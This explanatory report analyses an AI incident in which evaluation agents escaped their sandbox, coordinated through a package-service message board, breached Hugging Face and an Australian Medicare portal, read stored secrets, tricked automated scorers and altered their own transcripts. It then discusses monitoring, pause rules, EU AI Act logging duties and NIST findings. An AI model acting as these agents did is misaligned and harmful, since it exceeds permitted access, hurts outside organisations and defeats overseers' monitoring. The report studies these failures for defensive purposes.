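Less than 0.1% of the coding agents' traffic went unmonitored, mostly from unusual or local setups. That figure excludes the agents OpenAI runs in training, where software rewards them for completing tasks, and in evaluations, which measure what they can do. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI wrote that it had historically focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding rather than these research workloads. An operator should therefore calculate monitoring coverage as a share of all its agents that can use tools, including those with no human user.

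The breach began in ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents have to turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. They work in a sandbox, which is meant to be isolated from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July and explained that it had left its deployment safeguards off to measure the most the models could do. The main model was a research prototype that the company never planned to release. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was available to customers but ran with fewer safeguards in this test.

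The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often customers' agents would behave this way. In preliminary tests after the breach, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task.

Leaving the production filters on wouldn't have been enough to monitor the test. ExploitGym asks for hacking, and OpenAI says the filters would have flagged the answers as unsafe. A filter that flags every run can't distinguish an agent attacking its assigned target from one attacking Hugging Face. To do that, a monitor has to compare each action with a list of permitted targets in the threat model.

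### Warnings from May to July

The agents could install software from an internal package service, and they began using the service as a message board. The table follows OpenAI's account of what its staff noticed and did. The last column is an inference from those decisions, because OpenAI hasn't published the threat model it was using.

| Date | Signal | How staff understood it | Decision | Apparently missing from the threat model |
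|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents using the internet without permission | Not published | Research runs continued | Agents on separate tasks helping each other |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop | A hacking test that goes beyond its assigned target |
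| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package service | Someone had taken administrator-level control of the service | OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July | The same models looking for another way out |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI lists no alert of its own during the breach | – | Tests continued | An outside company as the victim |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual account activity | Unexpected behaviour in ExploitGym, with no known link to Hugging Face | Responders stopped the test and found the link the next day | OpenAI as the source of another company's breach |

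The behaviour began in ordinary training tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open. It spent a long time trying to reach the internet but failed. On 12 May, an agent with a similar problem left a note asking for a missing file, and the next day other agents found such notes and began to write their own. The agents' normal permissions already allowed them to post these notes.

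The agents needed the service for software packages, not for messages, so a rule could have raised an alert at the first file that wasn't a package. The earliest such file OpenAI has found dates from 20 April, 82 days before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face. But someone would first have had to think of messages between separate agents as a threat.

The June alert worked well as detection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* includes it among the signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on", but the responders did find the cause. The failure was in the decision that followed, which OpenAI hasn't explained. Tracing the traffic to ExploitGym may have reassured the responders, because people expect a hacking test to produce suspicious traffic. They also needed to ask whether the test allowed agents to attack that part of the network. Agents had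 gained administrator rights over the package service a day earlier, and they kept them until 5 July.

OpenAI discovered those rights only because its agents used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. OpenAI's staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known routes and told the supplier about the flaw. Two days later, OpenAI set the same models to work again on a test that still contained impossible tasks. Its response would have been sensible against a human intruder, who has to start again after losing access, but these intruders were models that OpenAI itself was running.

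On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. The refund shop's payment service raises an alert whenever an attempt to exceed its limit fails. The same rule at OpenAI would have given a warning 35 hours before agents reached the internet, at six minutes past midnight on 8 July. (All times for this incident are in UTC.)

One OpenAI team saw the message board in May, and responders found it again in June. But OpenAI wrote that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents weren't aware of the board or how much it mattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company "knew in late May", though it is more accurate to say that one team knew. The headline also goes further than OpenAI, which admitted only that some signals "could have triggered an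 earlier response".

Keeping all the warnings in one file would have made them more persuasive. Suppose staff initially see a 1% chance that the agents are heading for an outside break-in, and each warning is five times as likely to appear if they are as if they aren't. One warning raises the chance to about 5%, two to 20% and three to 56%. The true increase would be smaller because the warnings weren't independent; at least two stemmed from the same message board. But even at 5%, stopping the test is worthwhile if the break-in would do more than 20 times as much harm as the interruption.

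### From the breach to its discovery

On 8 July, agents started searching Hugging Face for material about their tests. They first extracted internal data from its servers at 04:38 on 11 July, and 26 minutes later they had posted live credentials on the message board. That afternoon, they ran their own commands on one of the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access in several parts of its infrastructure. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

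Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI was prepared for a breach at a supplier to harm it, but apparently not for the possibility that it had caused one. When another company reports an attack by an AI agent, a developer that is testing hacking agents should search its own records for traffic to that company. In this case, three days passed before OpenAI found the connection.

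OpenAI's security tool raised its next alert at 12:03 on 19 July, after detecting agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. This attack was separate from the events at Hugging Face. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself, and gained full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach. In its first public statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the events of 19 July, but Hugging Face had detected and stopped the break-in before OpenAI knew its models were responsible.

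### What independent researchers found

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour: two from METR, which tests what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack.

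More than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours of the first post and sent over a thousand messages. One wrote, "We've found other agents!" The expected number of messages between isolated agents is zero, so a monitor that counted them across all runs could have raised an alert almost at once. A monitor that judged each agent alone could also have caught many of them, because they often discussed cheating openly in their reasoning. But it might have shown responders hundreds of separate cheating cases instead of one organised campaign.

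Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. In its first account, in July, OpenAI had written that the agents wanted test solutions. The difference affects what to monitor, since a rule that detected only copied answers would miss an agent studying the scorer.

Agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. The researchers found altered entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. The alterations they saw were all small, obvious tests, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. But OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts, but OpenAI hasn't explained the discrepancy.

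In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents aimed to deceive the scorer rather than people, and they didn't seem to try to disguise their chains of thought. This supports OpenAI's later decision to monitor reasoning more widely. This pattern may not hold for future models, especially if they learn that someone reads their reasoning.

The investigation had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their article. They wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. It made mistakes they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They estimate that the analysis used about $400,000 in computing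 credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, though part of that was spent on the message board.

Safeguards and OpenAI's response were outside their scope, and they didn't see the company's report before it came out. The timeline of alerts and decisions therefore depends on OpenAI's own account.

### A slow rise in the training records

After the breach, OpenAI used its models to reread the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they had no permission to use. They did this most when the intended tools or internet access weren't working.

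Training had sometimes rewarded agents for taking unacceptable shortcuts. For example, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. The scoring software checked only the result, so it could reward copying without anyone intending it to. OpenAI also points out that a shortcut can be what a user wants, which makes it hard to define which shortcuts are unacceptable.

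The overall rate of unauthorised messages from the agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious ones, such as messages sharing data that an agent shouldn't have shared, rose sharply. Suppose a monitor finds 1,000 unauthorised messages a week throughout training, and the serious ones among them rise from five to 50. A monitor that tracks only the total will raise no alert. An operator needs a separate running total for each severity tier, with a baseline fixed at the start of training.

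Impossible tasks could also have served as an early warning. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. Even without knowing what agents might try, OpenAI could have monitored them more closely once they had spent a long time on a task that no model had solved. Giving them a way to report that a task was impossible, and rewarding them for using it correctly, might have removed some of the motive.

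OpenAI says it got better at finding these behaviours once it knew what to look for, so the rise may have been much harder to detect at the time.

### The Medicare portal

The search of old records also uncovered incidents that no alert had revealed. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent without the usual safeguards was looking for figures on medical spending when it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* describes the task as research into spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, so a monitor that covered only hacking tests would have missed the break-in.

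Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released in parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
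| 11 September | The agency's staff first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

A company that deleted its records after 30 days would have lost the evidence on 19 July, before it had any reason to look. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs and told the agency it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

The 29 days between the internal record and the email are harder to justify than the 54 days before the record. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that its response "was not good enough" and that it is better to inform an affected organisation even with only partial information. Only the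 agency could fix its portal, and it didn't know there was a problem. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have found out without the email. By contrast, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the stolen credentials.

OpenAI also sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office didn't learn of the incident until nine days after the email. A threat model that includes harm to outsiders should therefore specify whom to contact and how soon, and require a reply before anyone treats the contact as complete.

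By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents. It was reviewing about 50 petabytes of records at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, or over $15 million a month. Storing those records would cost about $1 million a month at the two cents per gigabyte assumed earlier for the refund shop. The review would probably have cost less if monitors had read more of the records as the agents produced them, because staff could have corrected the behaviour before it spread to so many runs.

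### A pause unless staff can rule out a real case

In its August report, OpenAI announced that it was extending chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluations of its most capable models, with the aim of covering every workload in which a model can use tools. It also set new rules for responding to alerts:

- Security and research staff should receive a notification within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something concerning.
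- The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff can end the experiment.
- If the staff can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, the company expects them to pause the activity.

On 27 June, the evaluation continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new pause rule, they would need positive evidence that the alert was false to let it continue. OpenAI is also developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and is deciding who has the authority to pause or restart work.

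Applied to the 19 July alert, the rule would have called for a pause by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. But staff have to know which workload to pause, and they connected that alert to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is building tools that can stop all agents of one type or on one evaluation, and is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

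An hour would have been too long at some points in the breach, because the agents shared Hugging Face's credentials 26 minutes after they first extracted data. The alert needs to come from an earlier step, such as when agents reached the internet, 76 hours before that first extraction.

The rule also creates pressure to avoid triggering it. Suppose a company gets 20 severe alerts a week, of which one is real, and staff can clear 15 of the false ones within half an hour. They will pause work five times a week, four of them unnecessarily. If each pause wastes $40,000 in computing and the real case would cost $10 million, the pauses are worthwhile. But the researchers lose hours every week and may never see the disaster the pauses prevented, so they may push for a narrower definition of "severe" or accept weak evidence that an alert is false. As with police referrals, the company should log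 each decision to clear or downgrade an alert, and recheck a sample later.

An incident in September may already have shown how well the process works. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested this account. If it is accurate and the alert was in the most severe class, the response took at least twice the permitted time. Faster detection wouldn't have helped much, because most of the delay came afterwards.

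### Testing a monitor on a breach that has already happened

OpenAI claims that if its current monitor had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day before" the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing, but a monitor's designers can easily make this kind of claim true by accident.

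OpenAI built the current monitor after studying the breach and knew which behaviour it had to recognise, so the monitor's performance on that breach is a poor guide to how well it would detect the next incident. OpenAI's agents may cause that incident in a way that nobody has described yet, just as few people had planned for a message board in a package service.

The claim also leaves out false alarms, since a monitor that paged staff about every agent would pass the same hindsight test. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. If there were 30,000 and the monitor paged staff about 1% of them, the relevant page would have been one of about 300.

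Finally, a page may not lead staff to stop a run. On 27 June, they investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue. Whether they would have stopped it on 9 July depends on the pause rule and how they applied it, and replaying old records through a monitor doesn't test either. A team could partly test this by giving the page to responders who don't know the outcome, with only the information available that day, and asking whether they would pause the run.

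OpenAI could test its monitoring against more incidents than the Hugging Face breach. According to IBTimes UK, the California complaint says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times and had made 27 of those cases public. These were not necessarily all successful attacks. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* adds that Bonta's office considers the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable, because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without enough oversight. The warnings of May and June give that argument some support, though the company's leaders may not have known what one team saw.

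OpenAI could adjust its monitor using 40 of those incidents, then run it unchanged on the other 40. If it caught 36, its recall would be 90%, with a margin of error of about nine points. OpenAI should also replay quiet weeks to count false alarms, as with Anthropic's superfans. The recall estimate would still be somewhat optimistic, because the 80 incidents include only those that someone found.

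## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged, and what NIST found missing

OpenAI can change its own rules for pausing agents and notifying outsiders, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes logging, monitoring and incident reporting legal duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These systems fall into two groups. The first is AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education. The second is AI that serves as a safety component in certain products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops and sells the system, and some on the deployer, which uses it.

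### From a foreseeable risk to an incident report

The Act's articles follow much the same order as the refund shop's table, from what could go wrong to what someone must do about it.

| Article | Duty | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and updates the analysis with monitoring data | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
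| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Which events, for most systems |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | How much longer |
| 26 | The deployer monitors the system and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | How often to check |
| 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime | Measures, baselines and alert thresholds |
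| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities | When a suspicious measurement becomes an incident |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes that the logs must serve: helping to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting the deployer monitor the system in use. The Act prescribes particular fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

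Other laws, especially on data protection, can override the six-month minimum. The Act also requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a provider whose threat model includes a harm that takes a year to appear would have trouble defending six months.

### Which duties apply now

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first four duties in the table because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. These duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists employment among the fields with the 2027 date.

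The Omnibus didn't postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* says incident reporting began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the tracker Digital Policy Alert says both articles have applied to providers of Annex I systems since then.

These two duties may require little in practice before the later dates. The Omnibus postponed both the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements against which providers must check their systems under Article 72. It also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, that exempts every high-risk system on sale today. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

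The exemption is poorly suited to gradual harm. A tool could become much less fair because its users or data changed, even if its design stayed the same. A provider that waited for a redesign before it started logging would have no baseline for detecting the change.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants, and recruiters read only the top tenth of the list. Each month, the company retrains the tool on recruiters' decisions about whom to interview. Annex III explicitly covers software that filters applications or evaluates candidates.

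One foreseeable harm is that the tool learns to mark down people with gaps in their employment. Women take more career breaks to care for children, so this would put them at a disadvantage even if the tool never saw an applicant's sex. This disadvantage could grow each time the tool is retrained, because applicants it ranks slightly lower get fewer invitations, and the next round of training counts the missing invitations as evidence that they were weaker candidates.

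The minimal log record would capture the tool's inputs, scores and versions. For this harm, the log also needs to cover what recruiters did.

| Event | What to record | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks an application | Coded applicant number, text the model received, score, rank, model version | Whether a career break lowers the score |
| A recruiter uses the list | Which applications the recruiter opened, and in what order | Whether people lower down had any chance |
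| A recruiter overrides the ranking | Old and new position, reason, recruiter | Whether human oversight corrects the tool |
| An employer changes the job criteria, or the provider retrains the model | Old and new versions, date, approver | When and why the ranking changed |
| An applicant complains | Application concerned, date, outcome of the review | A harm that the statistics missed |

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* supports logging recruiters' actions. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors aren't enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from poor delegation or oversight. If recruiters approved every ranking without opening the applications, a log of the model alone would look the same as if they had read every application carefully. This is the paper's argument about what compliance requires,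 and authorities may read Article 12 less strictly.

### Measuring a slow change in who gets shortlisted

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* treats drift detection as one way to use the logs for monitoring after sale. For the applicant tool, the provider could track the gap between the shares of men and women who reach the shortlist.

Suppose the provider's customers together receive 4,000 applications a month, half from women, and the tool shortlists 400. At launch, it shortlists 10% of women and 10% of men. Retraining then lowers the women's rate by 0.1 percentage points a month and raises the men's by the same amount. Chance alone would give the monthly gap between the two rates a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points, but the figures leave out this variation for simplicity. The last column shows the CUSUM total, with an allowance of 0.5, a limit of 5 and a baseline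 fixed at launch.

| Month | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.7% | 10.3% | 0.94 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 9.4% | 10.6% | 0.89 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 9.1% | 10.9% | 0.83 | 5.4: alert |
| 12 | 8.8% | 11.2% | 0.79 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 8.5% | 11.5% | 0.74 | 18.2 |

The running total raises an alert in the ninth month, after about 90 women have missed a shortlist they would otherwise have reached. A fixed limit of three standard deviations would not raise one until the fifteenth month, after about 240 women had missed out. EU law has no equivalent to the 0.8 ratio that US regulators have long used as a rule of thumb, below which they suspect discrimination. The tool would reach that ratio in the twelfth month.

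An alert doesn't prove discrimination, because the mix of applicants may have changed. The baseline would also include any bias present at launch, such as shortlisting 8% of women and 12% of equally qualified men on the tool's first day. The provider should therefore test the tool for bias before release as well as monitor it afterwards.

One employer often gets too few applications to measure this alone. With 40 applications a month, the gap would vary by 9.5 points by chance, ten times as much as before. The provider has to combine results from many employers, and should then check large employers separately in case the tool treats women worse at one of them.

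### When a report is due

In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several harms. One of these is a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, including equal treatment in hiring. The word "indirectly" matters here because a recruiter, not the tool, makes the final decision.

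Springlex's text of *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* requires the provider to report immediately once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act also sets deadlines, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Serious incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
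| Death | 10 days |
| Any other | 15 days |

The applicant tool would normally fall under the 15-day limit. But the Act's definition of a widespread infringement covers certain breaches that harm people in several member states, so a provider that sells the same biased tool across Europe might have only two days to report.

Suppose the CUSUM alert arrives on 1 March. On 9 March, engineers rerank stored applications with the career breaks removed, and many more women reach the shortlist. On 12 March, the company's lawyers conclude that the tool has probably caused unlawful discrimination. The 15-day reporting deadline is 16, 24 or 27 March, depending on when the provider is considered to have become aware of a serious incident. The statistical alert alone probably doesn't establish awareness, but the 9 March test comes much closer. A cautious provider would count from 9 March and report as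 soon as the lawyers finished. The Act lets the provider send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

The deployer's knowledge can matter too, so the sales contract should require employers to tell the provider about suspected discrimination within a day. The provider normally reports an incident to the authority in the country where it occurred. If the provider also developed the general-purpose model behind the tool, it must now report to the EU's AI Office instead.

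### Who chooses the threshold

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test a system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, but leaves the values to them. Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks. The Act does not require a provider to investigate at a particular value, such as when the ratio of shortlisting rates falls to 0.9 or a running total passes 5. This flexibility is sensible, since no single number would suit both an applicant-screening tool and a heart monitor.

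It also gives the provider a reason to set the threshold too high. The cost rule compares the cost of an investigation with the loss it would avert, so the threshold depends on whose losses the provider counts. Suppose an investigation costs €20,000. If the alert is real, acting on it would save the provider €50,000 in fines and lost customers, and applicants €400,000 in lost earnings. A provider that counts only its own losses would investigate when the probability that the alert is real exceeds 40%. If it also counted the applicants' losses, the threshold would fall to about 4%.

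With a high threshold, the provider would also discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. Regulators could counter this by asking for the reasoning behind each threshold, including the assumed costs, and by comparing providers of similar tools. That reasoning fits naturally in the monitoring plan, because Article 72 makes the plan part of the technical documentation.

### Guidance that hasn't arrived

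The Act originally required the Commission to set a compulsory template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, to give providers more freedom to fit the plan to their organisation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish both, which could leave providers of Annex III systems only three months before their other duties begin.

The Commission issued its draft guidance and reporting template for serious incidents in September 2025. The consultation ran until 7 November, according to the law firm Jones Walker. No final version seems to have followed, although Article 73's start date has passed. Providers can use the draft to prepare, but its interpretation of Article 73 could still change.

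Two technical standards on logging are also unfinished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that the European one, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft, and says the standard describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. An information model would help an employer's and a provider's software interpret the same event the same way.

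The European standard matters more for legal compliance because, if the EU formally adopts it as a harmonised standard, a system that follows it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* reports that the draft requires using risk management to identify which events to log, and that it refers to the ISO standard. A provider would still have to identify career breaks as a risk and decide how large a gap should trigger an alert.

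### Detailed logs and data protection

The applicant log contains people's work histories, and often their health problems or family circumstances. EU data-protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. The Omnibus confirms that this law applies to data processed under the AI Act. But the log is most useful when it contains everything the model received. Anthropic faced a similar conflict in 2025, when its privacy rules slowed the search for Claude's faults.

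Monitoring for discrimination worsens the conflict, because the provider can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Data-protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity and health, though not to sex or age. The Omnibus lets providers and deployers of high-risk systems use these categories to detect and correct bias, on strict conditions. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

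Several measures reduce the conflict, though each removes some evidence:

- **Short retention** limits what a thief can steal. But if the provider deletes everything after six months, the applications from the first three months will be gone when the alert arrives in the ninth. It could delete most applications on schedule, keep the monthly counts for years, and suspend deletion when an investigation begins.
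- **Restricted access** keeps the full record but lets only a few people read it, with a log of who looked and why. It doesn't protect applicants from those people or from someone who steals their passwords.
- **Redaction** removes names, addresses and other details before storage. If the tool marks down foreign-sounding names, deleting the names also deletes the evidence. The provider could test for this separately by giving the tool invented applications that differ only in the name.
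- **Aggregate analysis** replaces individual records with totals. Employers could send the provider only the number of people in each group who applied and reached the shortlist, which would also avoid sharing anyone's ethnicity. The totals would be enough for the CUSUM but wouldn't show why the gap grew, and a group of one would still identify someone.

As with linked accounts, the provider could work from totals and open individual records only after an alert. Replacing names with codes isn't enough to make those records anonymous. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning about AI agents that applies here too, that timestamps and activity details can help outsiders identify people even when an identifier reveals nothing.

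### What NIST found missing

That report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, is the full study behind the open questions that NIST published in March 2026. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, two small ones and one with 157 people. The report gives a total of more than 250 participants, although its attendance figures add up to 216. Its staff also reviewed 87 papers and sorted statements from both sources into six categories of monitoring:

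- functionality (whether the system still works as intended)
- operations (whether the service is consistent)
- human factors (how people and the system interact)
- security (attacks and misuse)
- compliance (laws and internal rules)
- large-scale impacts (effects on society)

The applicant tool would need at least three of these categories, because the harm combines a change in the model, recruiters' habits and a possible breach of law. There are six categories partly because staff asked three language models early on to suggest some and told them that about six should be enough. Staff and workshop participants later revised the list.

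Participants discussing drift asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and called for baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. According to the literature, the correct answers needed to check a live system are often late, expensive or unavailable. Hiring is an extreme case, since an employer never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done the job. This is a reason to measure shortlisting rates, which the provider knows immediately, even though they can't show whether each ranking was right.

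Rao and colleagues also found that logs are often spread across many systems. The AI Act may leave this problem in place, because Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and deployer each to keep only the logs they control. The provider may have the scores, while the employer has the interview decisions. Both could comply and still be unable to connect a low score with a rejection, unless they agreed in advance on a shared code for each application.

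One participant asked about monitoring frequency, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The threat model can be a better basis for choosing the frequency than a general rule. Monthly checks suit a bias that grows over nine months, but a faulty update could make the system rank thousands of people wrongly in a day, so the provider should also check after every retraining.

Participants' most general complaint was that monitoring lacks trusted standards and tools, that it is unclear what to measure, and that there is no clear plan for when something looks wrong. They also asked how anyone can trust a company's internal compliance monitoring. This is a fair question about the EU AI Act, because it lets providers choose their own thresholds.

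The study is good evidence that practitioners lacked agreed methods in mid-2025. The same problems often came up in the workshops and the literature, though the two weren't fully independent because participants suggested some of the papers. The study is weaker evidence about how common or serious each problem is. NIST chose whom to invite to the two smaller workshops and worked from notes instead of recordings. The number of times people mention a problem also doesn't measure the damage it does. For example, compliance received relatively little attention, but that doesn't make it less important to a provider covered by the Act.

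Rao and colleagues tested no monitors, so a provider can't learn from their report whether CUSUM would detect a biased ranking sooner than another method. The provider could find out by adding a small artificial penalty for career breaks to a copy of the tool, running old applications through it, and counting the months until each monitor raised an alert.
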